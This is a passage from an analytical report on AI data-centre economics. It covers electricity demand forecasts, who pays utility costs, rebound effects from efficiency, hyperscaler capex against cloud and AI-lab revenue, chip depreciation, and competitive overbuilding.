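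Efficiency also improved faster than forecast. Companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large, well-run data centres, and each new generation of equipment did more work per watt. In 2018, nearly two decades after the Forbes article, data centres used 76 TWh, or 1.9% of American electricity, according to Crosier and colleagues. Total American demand for electricity grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019.

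Today's forecasts have a much better starting point, because estimates of current data-centre use differ by about half rather than by a factor of eight. Even EPRI's highest figure for 2030 is 17% of the country's electricity. National demand, which is measured from utilities' sales records, is also growing. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report that it grew by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025. The US government expects it to grow by another 4% by 2027, according to Energy Connects.

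Cold weather and economic growth, as well as data centres, raised demand in 2025. Even if estimates of current demand are accurate, the forecast for 2030 could be wrong, because efficiency could again improve faster than forecasters expect. But a large error about current demand, like the one made in 1999, is much less likely now.

### Who pays if the load doesn't arrive?

When a utility builds a substation or a line, regulators usually let it recover the cost, plus a return, from its customers over several decades. A new data centre that uses the line heavily pays a large part of that cost. If the data centre uses less power than planned, the utility still has to recover the same amount, so other customers' rates go up.

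Suppose a utility builds upgrades for a 1 GW data centre and needs to recover $100 million a year. The site would pay all of it at full use. This table shows how much is left for the utility's other customers under two kinds of contract:

| What happens | Site pays only for what it uses | Site must pay for at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Site uses all the power it requested | nothing | nothing |
| Site uses half | $50 million a year | $20 million a year |
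| Site never opens | $100 million a year | $20 million a year, if the developer can pay |

If the utility has a million other customers, the worst case adds $100 a year to their average bill. The minimum payment cuts that to $20, but only if the developer can pay it. Many developers set up a separate company for each site, and that company may have no assets to pay for a line it never used. Utilities therefore also ask for deposits or a guarantee from a parent company.

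Such terms also discourage speculative requests. In 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that requires large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. The utility then reported that pending requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. McDonald sees regulators elsewhere moving towards similar long contracts and towards making developers contribute directly to infrastructure.

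Minimum payments still leave some risk with households. A contract might last 12 years, while a power line can last 40 or more, so if a data centre closes in year 13, other customers must pay the rest of the line's cost. Who bears the risk of building power plants varies by region. In states where utilities own the plants, customers usually pay for any plant that regulators approve, but in Texas and much of PJM's territory, private owners take most of the loss if demand falls short.

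A higher demand forecast can raise customers' bills before any servers are running, because it raises the price in PJM's auctions for future capacity. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres that should open in 2027 and 2028. If those sites open late, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need that year. A special tariff for a utility's own lines doesn't reduce this cost.

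The evidence on prices so far is mixed. PJM's capacity costs have risen, but the average American wholesale price in the second quarter of 2026 was about the same as a year earlier, according to the IEA (2026). Local prices can differ from that average, and household bills also include capacity payments and the cost of the grid.

More demand can lower electricity prices where the grid has spare capacity. The IEA compares a steady electricity user to reliable passengers on an airline route, who let the airline spread its fixed costs over more tickets. Where supply is tight, new demand requires expensive new plants and lines.

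Households can also lose from a forecast that is too low. In the Texas model by Crosier and colleagues, wholesale prices rise from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour over ten years if data centres keep arriving and nobody adds supply. With enough new power plants, prices fall.

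## Does greater efficiency lower AI's electricity demand or raise it?

AI's electricity use keeps rising despite large gains in efficiency. Those gains probably caused part of the rise by making new uses affordable. But customers don't seem to respond to lower prices strongly enough to explain all of it. Models can also do more, and more people use them. Efficiency could still leave data centres underused if it improved faster than customers found new uses for them.

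### The DeepSeek shock

On January 27, 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's new reasoning model, R1, and the low training cost the company had reported. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out $589 billion in the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to the financial news service MNI. Shares in some power companies fell further, with Vistra losing more than 28% and Constellation nearly 21%, Good (2025) reported for S&P Global.

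Investors reasoned that if a good model needed far less computing, the world would need fewer chips and power plants. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said DeepSeek cast doubt on forecasts of American electricity demand. Analysts at Evercore agreed that it eased AI's energy shortage, but added that cheaper AI might spread faster and keep power demand high. Part of the alarm came from misreading DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which covered only the final training of one model.

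Hyperscalers, the biggest buyers, largely confirmed or raised their spending plans, according to Shipp's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* (2026), written for the brokerage LPL Financial. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Shipp cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will increase their use by another 26% in 2026.

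The 2025 growth is weak evidence against the investors' view, because companies had ordered many of those servers before R1 came out. The 75% rise in planned spending for 2026 is stronger evidence, because the companies already knew about DeepSeek when they made those plans. AI shares fell sharply again in November 2026, but Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes the fall to the cost of financing AI, not to a gain in efficiency.

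### How the rebound effect works

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some of the energy saving. This is the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption.

Let e be the energy per task, and assume that the price of a task rises and falls in proportion to e. The price elasticity, ε, measures how strongly customers respond: a 1% fall in price increases use by about ε%. The number of tasks then varies as e^−ε, so:

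**total energy = energy per task × number of tasks ∝ e × e^−ε = e^(1−ε)**

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, e falls to 0.1 of its old value:

| ε | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% of the old total |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 100% |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 158% |

Efficiency lowers total energy if ε is below 1 and raises it if ε is above 1.

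The assumption about price holds for only some efficiency improvements. A smaller model or better software finishes a task in less chip time, which saves both electricity and hardware costs, so the price can fall almost as fast as the energy use. An improvement that saves only electricity has much less effect on the price. If electricity is 10% of the cost of computing, a 90% cut in the electricity used per task lowers the cost by just 9%. At an ε of 1.2, computing use would rise by only 12%, and total electricity use would fall to 11% of its old level.

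The formula also leaves out new uses. It describes how customers respond when the same service gets cheaper, but a better model can do work that no earlier model could do at any price. This new work adds to electricity demand whatever the value of ε.

A chip shortage also changes how efficiency affects electricity demand. The venture investor Tunguz writes in *There's not enough AI* that Alphabet and Amazon told investors in mid-2026 that they still couldn't meet demand. When customers are waiting, chips freed by a more efficient model immediately take on other work, so they do more but draw about as much power as before.

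### How strongly do customers respond to lower prices?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Its preferred estimate, based on daily price changes among companies that offer the same model, is an elasticity just above 1, meaning that when a company cuts its price by 1%, use of its service rises by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase comes from competitors' customers, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. The researchers therefore think a Jevons paradox across the market is unlikely in the short run.

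*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price. It reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap models, because people used them for many more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But higher token use isn't enough to show a Jevons paradox, since it occurs at any elasticity (ε) above zero. Token use must rise by a larger factor than energy per token falls.

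OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 produced a much larger response. OpenAI credited one of its own models with finding ways to run inference more efficiently (Willison, 2026). Including a temporary discount, prices on OpenRouter fell by up to 90% for GPT-5.6 Luna and up to 60% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. These changes imply elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9, respectively.

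These figures can't be applied to AI as a whole. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. About three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. Some customers may also have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere to get the discount.

Data from the corporate spending platform Ramp suggest a weaker response. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In August, the 1% of companies that spend the most on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. If the price they paid fell by 22%, as Anthropic's did between the start of August and early September, their token use rose by about 15%, which implies an elasticity of roughly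 0.6. However, some of the price drop came from companies choosing cheaper models.

All these estimates cover a few weeks or months. The long-run response could be stronger, because companies need time to build products around cheaper tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. A request of that size costs about 8 cents at Ramp's average price. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. At a thousand times today's price, the same request would cost $80, and few companies would run it thousands of times a day.

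Lower prices helped make coding agents practical, but nobody has measured how much of the agents' growth they caused. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tried to estimate how price affects the length of requests. Some of its methods suggested that lower prices made requests longer, and another suggested the opposite.

### How much has AI use grown?

The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres nevertheless used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have grown by:

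**1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15 times**

The main AI companies reported that their user numbers tripled over the past year, so each user would have run five times as many tasks. If efficiency had caused all this growth, ε would be about 1.18, just enough for a Jevons paradox.

However, the mix of tasks changed. The IEA estimates that a simple text query uses 0.05 Wh of electricity in the chips, while an agent that reasons through several steps uses about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. Video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as text.

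Even a small number of such tasks can hide a large gain in efficiency. Suppose that every task in the first year is a simple query that uses one unit of energy. In the second year, a simple query uses 0.1 units, but 1% of tasks go to agents that use 100 units each. The average is then:

**0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.1 units**

Energy per task has risen by 10% on average, even though simple queries have become ten times more efficient. A 50% increase in electricity use would then require only 36% more tasks. If every task had instead become ten times more efficient, the same increase would require 15 times as many tasks. Electricity use alone therefore doesn't show whether the number of tasks has grown modestly or 15-fold.

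The tenfold estimate may also overstate how quickly energy use falls in practice, because it compares the same task from one year to the next while customers keep moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that this shift kept the average price per token roughly constant in their data, even though the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Some of the electricity also goes to training, which doesn't depend directly on how many tasks users run.

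### When efficiency kept up with demand

Data centres' electricity use was nearly flat for much of the 2010s, even though people used far more online services. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that workloads in the world's data centres grew by 340% between 2015 and 2022, from 180 million to 800 million, while the data centres' energy use grew by only 20–70%. Energy per workload therefore fell by 62–73%.

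Much of the saving came from the move to large data centres, which a company can make only once. The IEA puts the average PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, at 1.89 for data centres that companies run for themselves and 1.13 for those of hyperscalers. That move therefore cuts electricity use by 40% for the same computing equipment. Eliminating all the remaining overhead would cut a hyperscaler's use by only another 12%.

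*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency gains once saved energy because people needed only a finite amount of computing, and that reasoning models remove this limit. A person can watch only so many hours of video, but a model can keep working on a hard problem for as long as someone pays for it. Agents can also run while nobody is waiting for an answer.

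The argument about people's time is persuasive, but customers still have limited budgets, and the companies in Ramp's data are already cutting back. The paper also suggests that efficiency is approaching physical limits. That is true of the best data-centre buildings, but leading chips have become 30–40% more efficient each year, and software has improved faster.

In a 2022 paper that predates ChatGPT, Meta reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged its developers to find new uses for AI (cited in *Expert Assessment*, 2025).

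### Projections to 2050

In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied how long efficiency could hold back American electricity demand from AI. They added AI computing to GCAM, a model that links the economy, energy and climate. In their model, electricity use equals the amount of computing multiplied by the energy per calculation. They assume that demand for AI computing rises by 2.5% when income rises by 1%, and by 0.7% when the price falls by 1%.

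| Scenario | Efficiency | AI electricity use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No improvement | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Slow | Improves by 180% per decade | Below the baseline |
| Rapid | Doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | "Implausibly low" |
| Stronger response to income (3.5% instead of 2.5%) | No improvement | About 2,100 TWh by mid-century |

Setting the price elasticity to 0.2 or 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5%, and Kim and colleagues conclude that income matters far more than price. But they kept efficiency fixed in this test. In the formula above, ε has no effect on total energy if e never changes, so the test can't show whether the rebound effect is large or small.

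The Rapid scenario also suggests that the model underestimates growth in AI use, because an ordinary rate of chip progress makes AI's electricity use implausibly low. Efficiency in the scenario doubles every 2.34 years, or rises 34% a year, which is no faster than leading chips have improved over the past decade. The model estimates demand mainly from national income, which can't capture a sudden shift to AI agents.

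The baseline has the opposite problem, since it assumes no improvement until 2050. The researchers also had to double their estimate of energy per calculation to match observed electricity use. They acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish between types of AI work and present the results as a way to explore conditions, not as a forecast.

In the IEA's high-efficiency scenario, companies choose smaller models and run more AI on users' devices. The world's data centres then use 868 TWh in 2030, 8% less than the 945 TWh in the IEA's main forecast, and the saving reaches 15% by 2035. The IEA assumes here that the extra efficiency doesn't increase AI use, so any rebound would make the real saving smaller.

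### Could a sudden gain leave data centres idle?

Shipp asks what would happen if a new model were 100 times more efficient rather than 20% more efficient. If ε is 0.8, a hundredfold gain would cut total energy use to 40% of its old level. He also imagines AI data centres running at half their capacity in 2035. He doesn't claim that either scenario is likely.

At the IEA's rate of tenfold a year, though, a hundredfold gain is only two years of normal progress. The danger to data-centre owners is a gain that comes all at once. If a full data centre became ten times more efficient overnight and its customers tripled their use every year, the work would fill 10% of the site at first, 30% after a year and 90% after two. For an owner whose chips last five years, two years of mostly idle machines could turn a profit into a loss.

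If a sudden gain in efficiency left chips idle, AI companies could use some of them for training and research. Other customers would use some too, as long as they were still waiting for capacity. The gain would therefore do the most damage after the current shortage ends, when builders have finished many of the sites they are planning now.

Falling token prices alone wouldn't show that this had happened. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* points out that lower prices can bring enough extra use to increase demand for data centres. It would take several measurements together to tell a sudden efficiency gain from weak demand or a shortage:

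| | Tasks completed | Power drawn by existing AI sites | Rental price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency outpaces demand | Rising | Falling | Falling |
| Customers lose interest | Flat or falling | Falling | Falling |
| Chips or power are scarce | Rising slowly | Close to the limit | High or rising |

The first two cases differ in the number of completed tasks, which is also the hardest figure to observe. Token counts are a poor substitute, because one agent can use as many tokens as thousands of simple queries. Utilities can measure the power a site draws, but only the operator knows how much of it goes to training, paid work or idle machines. The IEA has called on technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Monthly figures for each type of work, with the share of chips in use, would show a glut long before annual electricity statistics did.

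## Can AI revenue pay for the data centres?

The largest cloud companies' revenue is growing about fast enough to pay for their new data centres if the chips keep earning well for around five years, but not if they do so for only three. Some of this revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised to spend far more on computing than they currently earn, so whether the data centres pay off also depends on how fast those two companies' sales grow.

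### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the year at $720–740 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex, and the figures for it here come from Yicai:

| | Capex, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
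|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

(The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn gives Amazon's capex as $75.9 billion, probably because it leaves out leased equipment.)

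The table leaves out Oracle, whose financial quarters end a month earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft may be an exception, as it said in its July earnings call that it expected free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

The companies don't report AI spending separately. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's third-quarter spending. Removing the rest of Amazon's spending leaves about $183 billion for the four companies. That is close to an upper limit for AI spending, because cloud data centres also run ordinary websites and databases.

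Some of the increase in capex pays for more expensive memory chips rather than more computing. Microsoft said its capex included higher memory and storage costs, but gave no dollar figure. Morgan Stanley expects memory to make up more than half of global cloud capex in 2027, according to Yicai. If memory made up half of capex and its price had doubled, a quarter of the spending would cover the price increase and buy no extra equipment.

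Accounting also affects reported capex. In July, Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. That means some future leases won't count as capex, so the company will report lower spending even if it uses just as many buildings.

Over the past year, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70%, to $62 billion. Amazon's went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion, even though its operations generated 29% more cash, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter. But a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of AI chip systems for sale raised that ratio by reducing operating cash flow. Suppliers'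 late delivery of data-centre capacity contributed to Microsoft's positive free cash flow.

Profits have held up better than cash because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, through a charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, a sixth of its capex. It puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres. If the data centres last 20 years on average, a year of capex at the third-quarter rate would add about $6.5 billion to quarterly depreciation. Much of the cost of the current boom has therefore not yet been deducted from profits.

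### What cloud customers are paying

The backlog in this table is the value of contracts that customers have signed but the company has not yet fulfilled:

| | Revenue, third quarter | Growth in a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion, including Microsoft's other business contracts |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $514 billion in the second quarter |

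The revenue figures come from Amazon (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) and *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The backlog figures come from Wallstreetcn, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* and FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*.

Together, the three businesses took in $110 billion, about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. Not all of this revenue comes from AI, and Google Cloud's figure includes office software and sales of whole chip systems. The businesses are also very profitable, with operating margins of 39% at AWS and 36% at Google Cloud.

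Meta has no comparable cloud business and earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising. Its revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter, while its operating profit, excluding a large legal charge, grew by only 11%. Outsiders can't tell how much AI added to that revenue. At Alphabet, AI may be taking revenue from search, where revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead.

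A backlog's reliability depends on its customers. In July, Microsoft said its backlog had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. These figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $215 billion, nearly a third of the total. Anthropic had committed about $250 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft by September, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), which cites Reuters. If the backlogs include all these commitments, the two AI companies account for at least a quarter of the $1.8 trillion in the table.

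Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading model developers. But its backlog of contracted work barely changed between June and September, so new contracts only just replaced the work it delivered.

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay their bills?

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

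Anthropic's commitments are a bigger concern than its losses. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and roughly half of that falls due by 2030. That half comes to about $110 billion a year over four years, while revenue is running at $68 billion a year. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter, it would pass $110 billion by early 2028. Growth was 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If sales fall short, Anthropic has limited room to cut its spending, because about 80% of the commitments it had disclosed by September are non-cancellable.

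OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its revenue tripled to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but it used up $3.7 billion of cash, or 65 cents for every dollar of revenue. It has committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, an average of about $175 billion a year. According to Global Rift, the company doesn't expect a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need annual revenue of nearly $200 billion.

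Adding AI companies' revenue to cloud companies' revenue would count some of the money twice. If a law firm pays an AI company $100, and the AI company pays $60 of it to a cloud company for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the law firm has paid only $100. If the AI company instead spends $165 on computing, the cloud company reports $165 of revenue, and at least $65 of it comes from the AI company's investors.

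It makes sense to judge whether a data centre pays for itself by what its owner receives. AI companies' earnings from their own customers indicate how long they can keep paying the owner.

### How much revenue does $100 billion of data centres need?

Suppose that a company spends $60 billion on chips and other computing equipment and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. It wants a return of 10% a year. The yearly payment that recovers a cost with this return works like a mortgage payment:

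**yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. For chips that last five years, the fraction is 0.264, so $60 billion of chips needs $15.8 billion a year.

At the top of the IEA's cost range, $100 billion buys about 2 GW of data centres. The electricity to run them at full power costs about $1.1 billion a year at 6 cents per kWh. A rough assumption for staff, maintenance and other running costs is $3 billion a year.

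| Revenue needed each year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $15.8 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Electricity | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and other costs | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Total | $24.6 billion | $32.9 billion |

If the owner wanted only to get its money back, with no return, the totals would be $18 billion and $26 billion.

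Changing one assumption at a time in the five-year case shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Extra revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Chips last three years | $8.3 billion |
| Chips last five years but earn 20% less each year | $6.8 billion in the first year |
| Investors require 15% instead of 10% | $3.8 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and other costs double | $3.0 billion |
| Buildings last 10 years instead of 20 | $1.8 billion |
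| Electricity price doubles | $1.1 billion |

The two totals depend most on how long the chips last and least on the price of electricity. They also depend on the share of spending that goes into chips. Microsoft puts about three-quarters of its capex into short-lived equipment, and using that share would raise the totals to $26.8 billion and $37.1 billion. An owner that rents out only 70% of its capacity has to charge 43% more per hour to earn the same revenue as at full capacity.

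### Applying the calculation to 2026

If AWS keeps its 65% share of Amazon's capital spending, AWS, Microsoft and Alphabet will invest about $510 billion in 2026. Paying for this would take about $125 billion of extra revenue a year if the chips last five years, or $168 billion if they last three. The three cloud businesses added revenue at an annual rate of $157 billion over the past year, which is enough if the chips last five years but slightly too little if they last three.

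The comparison is rough. It ignores what Microsoft and Alphabet earn by using the equipment for their own products, such as Copilot and Search. But cloud revenue also has to pay for programmers and sales staff, and some of the new equipment only replaces old machines. If chips lasted three years, companies would have much more to replace, so the shortfall would be larger.

Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. If the three cloud companies' share of that spending stayed the same, their cloud revenue would have to grow by 39% if chips last five years, or 52% if they last three. It grew by 56% over the past year, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. So growth of 39% looks achievable for another year, but the revenue needed rises whenever the companies increase their spending.

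Others are more pessimistic. In *I've done some sums* (November 2026), the economist John FitzGerald concluded that many AI investors could lose heavily, because it is hard to see how AI can deliver them a return. FT中文网's *The impossible maths of the AI boom* reports a Financial Times calculation that hyperscalers, whose current revenue is $1.5 trillion, would need an extra $2–5 trillion a year to earn a 10% return. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI would have to bring in $2 trillion a year by 2030.

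These estimates, in the trillions, are much larger than the sums for 2026. If every $100 billion invested requires $24.6 billion in annual revenue, $2 trillion a year would pay for about $8 trillion of data centres, or 11 years of capex at the 2026 level. The Financial Times and Bain estimates therefore make sense only if spending keeps rising for years, or if AI revenue has to cover many costs besides data centres. Companies can still cancel much of that future spending if revenue is lower than expected.

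Such figures date quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in September a hedge fund's estimate that AI revenue was running at $15–20 billion a year and needed to reach $160 billion just to cover the depreciation of that year's data centres. Anthropic alone now takes in as much in a quarter as the fund estimated for all AI revenue in a year. But the revenue needed has also risen, because the fund's calculation was based on about $400 billion of spending, and spending has since grown.

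Spending forecasts have also been too low. According to the bond manager PIMCO, analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $480 billion at the start of 2026, and have since raised their estimate to $690 billion. The increase shows how determined the companies are to build, but it is weaker evidence of success than rising revenue.

### How quickly do AI chips lose their value?

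The economist David McWilliams calls AI hardware "digital lettuce" because it loses value quickly. *Top Economist Warns That AI Data Center Investments Are “Digital Lettuce”* argues that constant use wears chips out and that they may also become obsolete. Obsolescence is probably the bigger threat, because in CoreWeave's tests Nvidia's Rubin produced two to five times as much output per megawatt as the system before it.

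Companies assume much longer lives than three years in their accounts, but those assumptions don't prove how long the equipment will last. Alphabet uses six years for servers. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Spreading $60 billion of chips over six years gives $10 billion of depreciation a year, compared with $20 billion over three years. A company that assumes too long a life overstates its profits at first, then has to write off the difference.

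Rental prices are better evidence because customers pay them. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022. At the 2026 rent of $2.40 an hour, an H100 that is always rented out still earns $21,000 a year. Customers pay this much for a four-year-old design, which is strong evidence against a three-year useful life. Chinese customers also bought Nvidia chips from the H200's generation, though export controls kept them from getting anything newer.

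But the current shortage of chips supports the H100's rent. An owner would keep the chip running even at a quarter of that rent, so companies' continued use of old chips doesn't prove that those chips have earned the return their owners expected.

Owners can protect themselves from falling prices with long contracts. In October 2025, CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported that Microsoft was matching its purchases of short-lived equipment to the length of customers' contracts. However, the contracts in its backlog had an average of 2.3 years left in July. Although that average includes ordinary software contracts, it suggests Microsoft bears the risk of falling prices for much of a chip's life.

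Overall, the evidence supports a working life of at least five years, with earnings that fall as the chip ages. Those falling earnings can make even a long-lasting chip a poor investment. In the break-even calculation, chips that last five years but earn 20% less each year need $31 billion of revenue in the first year, almost as much as chips that last only three years.

### How solid is the demand?

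Cloud companies are still short of capacity. In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand continued to exceed supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. Executives have a reason to overstate demand, but Microsoft's results support their claims. When its engineers got more work out of existing chips, the company sold the extra capacity within the same quarter.

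Customers are also paying by usage, which is better evidence of demand than a subscription that staff may ignore. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers using Microsoft's pay-per-use Copilot credits grew by more than 75% in the third quarter. At GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, use of credits for AI agents more than doubled. Microsoft didn't give dollar amounts, so this growth could be from a small base. Copilot's subscription business is clearly large, with over 30 million paid seats by July.

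AI companies may be attracting some of this demand by charging too little. In December 2025, Andy Wu told Harvard (2025) that every chatbot answer costs its provider money, so growth alone doesn't make the business profitable. OpenAI's cash losses still fit that argument, but Anthropic's results don't fit it well, since its revenue has grown 12-fold in a year and its operating loss is small. Meta says its Muse agent needs to become much cheaper to run before it can make a profit.

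At least some customers will evidently pay more for a better AI product, so low prices are not the only reason they want AI. GitHub began charging for Copilot by use in June 2026, and its Copilot revenue for the quarter was over 60% higher than in the previous quarter. Hood also said in October that prices for tokens from high-quality models were higher than Microsoft had expected.

Across the market, though, the price of a token is falling. If customers respond as weakly to lower prices as they appeared to in Ramp's data, the 41% drop in what American businesses paid per token between March and September would cut existing customers' spending by about 19%. So far, new customers and new uses have more than made up for this. At Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to many AI models, the number of tokens rose almost 17-fold in a year, while spending by the largest American companies rose nearly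 sevenfold.

Losing a few customers could hurt AI companies badly. Two customers provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing one could cut its sales by more than a tenth. Anthropic might then be unable to meet its commitments to its cloud suppliers.

The benefits to businesses are uneven. In August, The Irish Times (2025) reported a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95% of the companies surveyed had seen no return on generative AI. That survey predates most of the growth in AI agents, and many companies have bought far more AI since. England's National Health Service, for example, is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, employees saved an average of 43 minutes a day. But even committed customers are looking for savings, as the cuts by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data showed.

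If demand weakens, cloud companies can limit their losses by buying fewer chips. Hood told analysts that chips are the largest part of Microsoft's capex and have fairly short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases. Others may find it harder to cut back, such as Alphabet, which had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026.

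## Could competition and debt cause overbuilding even if demand is real?

Companies competing for the same customers can together build more data centres than the market justifies, even if each company's plan makes sense on its own. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, but this estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The evidence that companies are borrowing more to build is stronger, and this debt would make a bust more damaging.

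### How sensible companies overspend together

Suppose that n equally good companies compete for a prize worth V, such as all the future earnings from AI services. Each company's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. If one company spends x and all the companies together spend X, its profit is:

**profit = V × x ÷ X − x**

The company keeps spending more until its last dollar brings in exactly one extra dollar of the prize, which happens when:

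**V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1**

Because the companies are identical, each spends X ÷ n. Substituting that for x gives:

**X = V × (n − 1) ÷ n**

Two companies together spend half of the prize, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%. This table shows what happens to five companies competing for $1,000 billion:

| | Company spends | Company wins | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five spend the same | $160 billion | $200 billion | $40 billion |
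| All five halve their spending | $80 billion | $200 billion | $120 billion |
| One company halves its spending alone | $80 billion | $111 billion | $31 billion |

All five companies would be better off if they all spent less, but a company that cuts back alone loses money. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) calls this a "strategic trap" and argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm. That is slightly too strong for this simple contest, because the best level of spending depends on what rivals do. If the other four companies together spent the full $1,000 billion, the fifth would do best to spend nothing.

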